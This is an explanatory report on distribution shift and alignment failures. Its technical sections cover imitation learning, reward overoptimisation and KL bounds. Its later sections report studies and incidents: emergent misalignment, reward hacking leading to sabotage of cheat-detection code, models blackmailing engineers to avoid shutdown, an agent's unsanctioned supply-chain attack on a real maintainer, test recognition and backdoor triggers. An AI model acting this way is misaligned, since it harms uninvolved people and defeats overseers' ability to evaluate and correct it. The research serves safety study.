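So far, the deployment distribution Q has depended on facts about the world, such as which hospital buys the model. When a model's outputs affect its later inputs, Q also depends on the model. Let Q_f be the deployment distribution for model f. The shift term is the risk of f on Q_f minus its risk on P. Replacing f with another model g changes the deployment distribution to Q_g, so even labelled data from the deployment of f may not represent the data g will receive.

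*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when developers retrain a model after its predictions have changed the distribution. Suppose a forecaster predicts a number θ, people react to the forecast, and the average outcome becomes 10 + bθ. Each retraining replaces θ with the latest average. If b is 0.5, the forecasts run 10, 15, 17.5 and converge to 20, where the forecast equals the outcome it produces. If b is 1.5, they run 10, 25, 47.5 and grow without limit. The paper proves that, for losses that are smooth and curved enough, retraining converges if the distribution responds weakly enough to the model.

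### How small errors compound

In imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert's action in each state, such as a driver's steering at each position on the road. The training data contain only the states that the expert reached. If the agent makes a mistake and drifts towards the verge, it enters a state that, like those of group C, never occurred in training.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) bounded the resulting cost in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the expert's cost is zero. At each step, the agent errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake, and every step from then on costs 1.

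1. Until its first mistake, the agent stays in the expert's states. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε.
2. A first mistake at step t costs at most T − t + 1.

Adding up over all the steps gives

expected cost ≤ ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT²

With ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, the sum is 0.505 and the simpler bound εT² is 1. If each mistake affected only the step on which it occurred, the expected cost would be at most εT = 0.01, so compounding can multiply the cost by about 50. The risk per step can therefore rise from 0.01% in training to about 0.5% in deployment.

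About 99% of runs contain no mistake, so the average loss comes entirely from the remaining 1%, which lose about half their steps. The average loss is much larger on longer tasks. With the same ε and 1,000 steps, the agent can lose about 48 steps per run on average.

### When the square disappears

One remedy is to collect labels in the states that the agent reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a method for this, DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The agent runs, the expert labels the states it reached with the correct actions, and the agent retrains on all the data so far. The error rate ε is now measured on the agent's own states. If a mistake adds at most u to the total loss when the expert takes over afterwards, the bound is of order uεT. For u = 5 and the same ε and T, that is 0.05. The bound can grow with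 T² again only if mistakes are irreversible, because u can then be as large as T.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that recorded demonstrations alone are sometimes enough. Their analysis measures errors per run instead of per step. If the expert's policy belongs to a class of a million deterministic policies, about 168,000 recorded runs guarantee, with 95% confidence, that any policy in the class that matches all of them departs from the expert in at most 0.01% of runs. This follows from the earlier argument about models that make no mistakes on a sample. A run in which the policy departs from the expert has a cost of at most T = 100, so the expected cost is at most 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01.

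The two results are consistent. Over 100 steps, a per-step error rate of 0.01% allows mistakes in up to 1% of runs, and the second factor of T comes from this difference between the per-step and per-run rates. Foster and colleagues' result assumes that the expert's policy is in the learner's policy class, so it doesn't apply to an agent that lacks information the expert had.

When a language model writes a long answer, each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Agents built on language models can also affect their later inputs by changing files and sending messages. When a task outgrows the amount of text the model can take in, the agent typically summarises its work and continues from the summary, a step known as compaction. An error in the summary is then part of the input to every later step.

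### Optimising against a learned reward

Training can move a language model's outputs away from the data its designers relied on. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict these preferences. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model was trained on the answers people compared, but training the language model changes which answers the reward model has to score. This training favours high-scoring answers, including those the reward model overrates.

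The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-n, which generates n answers and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. Suppose 1% of answers are bad but the reward model scores them above all others. Best-of-n then returns a bad answer whenever it generates at least one. With n = 16, the probability of this is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 14.9%, so bad answers become about 15 times as common. Best-of-n never makes any answer more than n times as likely, so the largest-weight bound is 16 × 1% = 16%, close to the actual 14.9%.

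Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human raters, trained smaller ones on its judgements, and optimised against the smaller ones. The predicted reward kept rising, while the stand-in's reward rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain in the stand-in's reward closely followed

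d × (α − βd), where d = √KL

and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain is negative beyond twice that distance.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model π from the original model π₀. It is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y from the new model. Developers commonly subtract a penalty of b × KL from the predicted reward. The best possible model under that objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

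π₀(y) × exp(predicted reward of y / b)

With b = 0.1, overrating an answer by 1 multiplies its odds against other answers by about 22,000. A larger b limits that effect but also limits the improvement in good answers.

### What a limit on KL guarantees

Pinsker's inequality says that the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(KL/2). Total variation in turn limits the change in risk for any loss between 0 and 1, so

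| risk of new model − risk of original model | ≤ √(KL/2)

when both models answer the same prompts.

| KL for the whole answer | Largest possible change in risk |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 50 points |
| 2 | 100 points |

The guarantee holds for every such loss, including harms that the reward model misses entirely, but it becomes vacuous even at a small KL. Best-of-16 has a KL of at most ln 16 − 15/16 = 1.84, for which Pinsker's inequality allows a change of 96 points, whereas the actual change above was 14 points. The inequality does not depend on how rare the bad answers were to begin with. KL also adds up over the words of an answer, so an average of 0.01 per word comes to 2 for an answer of 200 words, which is enough to make the bound vacuous.

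Even under a tight limit on KL divergence, a rare harm can become much more common. Raising the probability of a harmful kind of answer from one in a billion to one in a thousand takes a KL divergence of only about 0.013. Pinsker's inequality correctly limits the resulting change in risk to 8 percentage points, but the harmful answer has become a million times more common.

A KL limit defines a ball of distributions, as distributionally robust optimisation does, but the developer can enforce the radius during training instead of guessing it. The limit covers only the change in answers, averaged over the training prompts, and does not restrict the prompts that users send. Replacing the learned reward with a program that checks answers, as Zhu and colleagues did for their generalisation bound, removes the reward model's errors but not the shift in prompts.

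### Goals that fit the training data equally well

An agent can stay competent after a shift and still pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level. When they placed the coin at random in a few per cent of training levels, the agent missed it less often.

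Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks in ways that are hard to predict. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, some said that AI should rule over people, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers had selected those eight questions, and the rate was about 6% on a broader set that they fixed in advance.

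In a control experiment, the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The answers contained the same kind of code, but the fine-tuned model didn't become misaligned in this way, so the code alone doesn't explain the effect. Fine-tuning apparently strengthened some broader disposition that would lead a model to give people flawed code without telling them.

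Training on realistic tasks can also cause misaligned behaviour outside those tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training environments where cheating was possible. After the model learned to cheat, in 12% of attempts it also tried to sabotage research code meant to detect cheating. Safety training on ordinary chats made it behave well in chat-like tests, but some misaligned behaviour persisted when it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the other misaligned behaviour, though the model still cheated.

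### Which alignment training carries over

The persistence of bad behaviour in agent tasks matches Anthropic's explanation of an earlier failure. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to the fact that nearly all the data meant to make the models harmless consisted of chats without tools, while the tests had the model act on its own. They think the model fell back on expectations from its original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI. In one test, misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

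Researchers compared several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. The first kind closely resembled the tests, which tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Size in tokens (word pieces) | Average misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
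| Similar dilemmas, model also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas with such reasoning, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data were the least like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave an opinion. Training on them gave the same reduction in misbehaviour with about 1/28 of the text. Another copy of the model drafted each answer and then rewrote it to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so most of the benefit depended on the quality of the answers.

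A low score after training on dilemmas like those in the tests, unlike one after training on advice, is mainly an estimate of training risk, because the training brings the test cases inside the training distribution. In an automated audit over a wider range of situations, the advice-trained model had the lowest overall misbehaviour of the models compared, whereas training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call training on similar dilemmas risky because it hides misalignment on the test without removing much of it. They see the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the similar dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. That comparison is weaker evidence because the two models also differ in other ways.

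In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories of AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In smaller models, the benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Adding unused tools and more varied instructions to chat-based training also helped a little.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, offer a clue about why such documents matter. They trained models first on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. The examples fitted both sets of values, and the earlier documents determined which set the model adopted, just as a learner's default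 preferences determine which of the two red-pixel rules it learns.

Training that targets a measured failure can also carry over to new tests and models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits over several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In each case the test or model changed, but researchers had already identified the failures, which makes this a milder shift than moving from chats to autonomous action.

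Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a less favourable overall judgement, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the experiments, in which the effects of some training data carried over to some unfamiliar tests. No theorem predicts which data will do so, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their methods work. Their tests cover a finite set of situations, and most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models.

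### Right answers and wrong actions

A model can give the right answer about a situation and still act wrongly in it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network as an exercise. The model also had access to the real internet. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software the target might use). It submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

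The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this mistake explained the attack. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code, replaced misleading words such as "persona" and "sim", and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses to its commands, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

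With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. Correcting the summary was therefore not enough to stop the attack, so an early error that compounded does not fully explain the incident.

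The model received the same facts in the questions and the task, but had to use them differently. Its answers to the questions were therefore a poor guide to how it acted in the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lack the details about its training that they would need to test this.

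Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. The size of the gap depends on how the question is worded. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for a coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the task continue. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helped to complete tasks, but their evidence is indirect.

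They then built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was specific to one incident. Each scenario gave the model a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
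| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same measured rate, but their stated reasons suggest they would respond differently to a shift. If attacks became easier, GPT-5.5's rate might rise while Opus 5.5's might not. This evidence is only indicative, because the reasons come from the models' own written reasoning and were sometimes hard to classify. Opus 4.8's measured rate may also be too low, since it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

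### When a model can tell a test from use

The later Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also showed much more awareness that the scenario was an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

The two-regime formula from the start of the report shows the problem. Suppose that a model recognises a test in a share t of tests and wrongly takes a situation for a test in a share u of real use. It misbehaves at rate a when it thinks it is in a test and at rate b otherwise. If nothing else differs,

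rate in use − rate in tests = (t − u) × (b − a)

Suppose a model classifies 90% of test inputs and 1% of inputs in real use as tests. If it never misbehaves on inputs it classifies as tests, and misbehaves on 10% of the rest, its misbehaviour rate is 1% in testing and 9.9% in use. Running more tests only makes the 1% estimate more precise, because every test input comes from the test distribution rather than from real use.

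If evaluators could identify the tests that the model failed to recognise, they could weight those more heavily. Here the weight would be 0.99/0.1 = 9.9, and the weighted estimate would be correct. As t approaches 100%, almost no such tests remain. At 100%, the tests contain no information about b, and the argument about two problems with the same training data applies.

Betley and colleagues created an artificial case in the emergent-misalignment study by training a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions less than 0.1% of the time, so an evaluator who didn't know the trigger would have found almost nothing wrong. With the trigger, it gave misaligned answers more often than the ordinary fine-tuned model, whose rate was 20%.

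A model that recognises a test may also behave worse in it than in real use, because it thinks that its surroundings are simulated and nobody can be hurt. In that case a is larger than b. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. But this doesn't show that real use is safe, because models can hold the same belief there. Mythos 5 attacked a real person while calling that person simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that models thought they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. They recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

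Evaluators usually estimate t from what models write in their reasoning or say when asked. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model recognises a test without writing that it has, evaluators will underestimate t. Lindsey's team is developing monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Evaluators can also build tests from records of real use, which brings t closer to u.

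### Whether "distribution shift" is the right name

One objection to this whole account is that better theorems about changing distributions would not remove the main danger. Solomonoff induction illustrates the objection, because it is an idealised method of prediction that doesn't assume cases are independent or come from a fixed distribution. It considers every computer program that could generate the data, gives a program of k bits a weight of 2^(−k), and drops programs when they predict wrongly. If the true program is deterministic and has 1,000 bits, the method gives the correct next symbol a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence.

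This is a strong guarantee about the number of errors, but it doesn't limit when they happen or how much harm they do. A program that agrees with the true one until a moment when a wrong answer would be disastrous keeps its weight up to that moment. A learner could therefore make very few errors, but make them where they matter most. This setting has no separate P and Q, so strictly speaking there is no distribution shift.

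Dropping the identical-distribution assumption does not by itself solve the problem, so the objection is correct on that point. But a trained model with fixed weights does have a distribution of test inputs and a distribution of deployment inputs. If the two were the same, including everything the model could use to tell them apart, its average behaviour would also be the same. A model that behaves well in tests and badly in deployment is therefore responding to some difference between them. "Distribution shift" is an accurate name for this, but it is misleading if taken to mean a large or accidental change. The difference can be as small as a date or a file name, just as a single pixel is enough for the XOR rule. The loss can change too, because the same wrong command may do no harm in a simulation and great harm on a real server. The shift term must then use the deployment loss.

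### What incidents reveal about rates

A documented incident shows that a behaviour can occur, and researchers can replay it to test explanations. To estimate how often the behaviour occurs, they also need to know how many comparable situations there were and how investigators found the cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of UK AISI's 43 runs, or 21%. The technical paper on the incident, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, reports 19 instances in 122 attempts across the agents tested.

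Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no further case as severe, which would make the rate about one in 120 million. But most of those transcripts did not involve hacking, and all four incidents occurred in exercises from one outside partner, where a faulty set-up had connected the models to the internet. The count may also be incomplete, because an earlier search had missed one of the four.

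The figures of 21% and one in 120 million describe very different sets of situations, and neither estimates the rate for a use such as a coding assistant in an office. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its tests are deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. The 21% figure is uncertain even for those tests because it comes from only 43 runs. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 36%.

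Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, which would put its rate below about 1% if the runs were independent. But the runs were three repetitions of 100 scenarios, and counting only the scenarios as independent raises the limit to about 3%. Both limits apply only to scenarios like those 100. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 real tasks, investigators would need about 30,000 randomly chosen tasks from actual use, and they would have to recognise the behaviour when it occurred.
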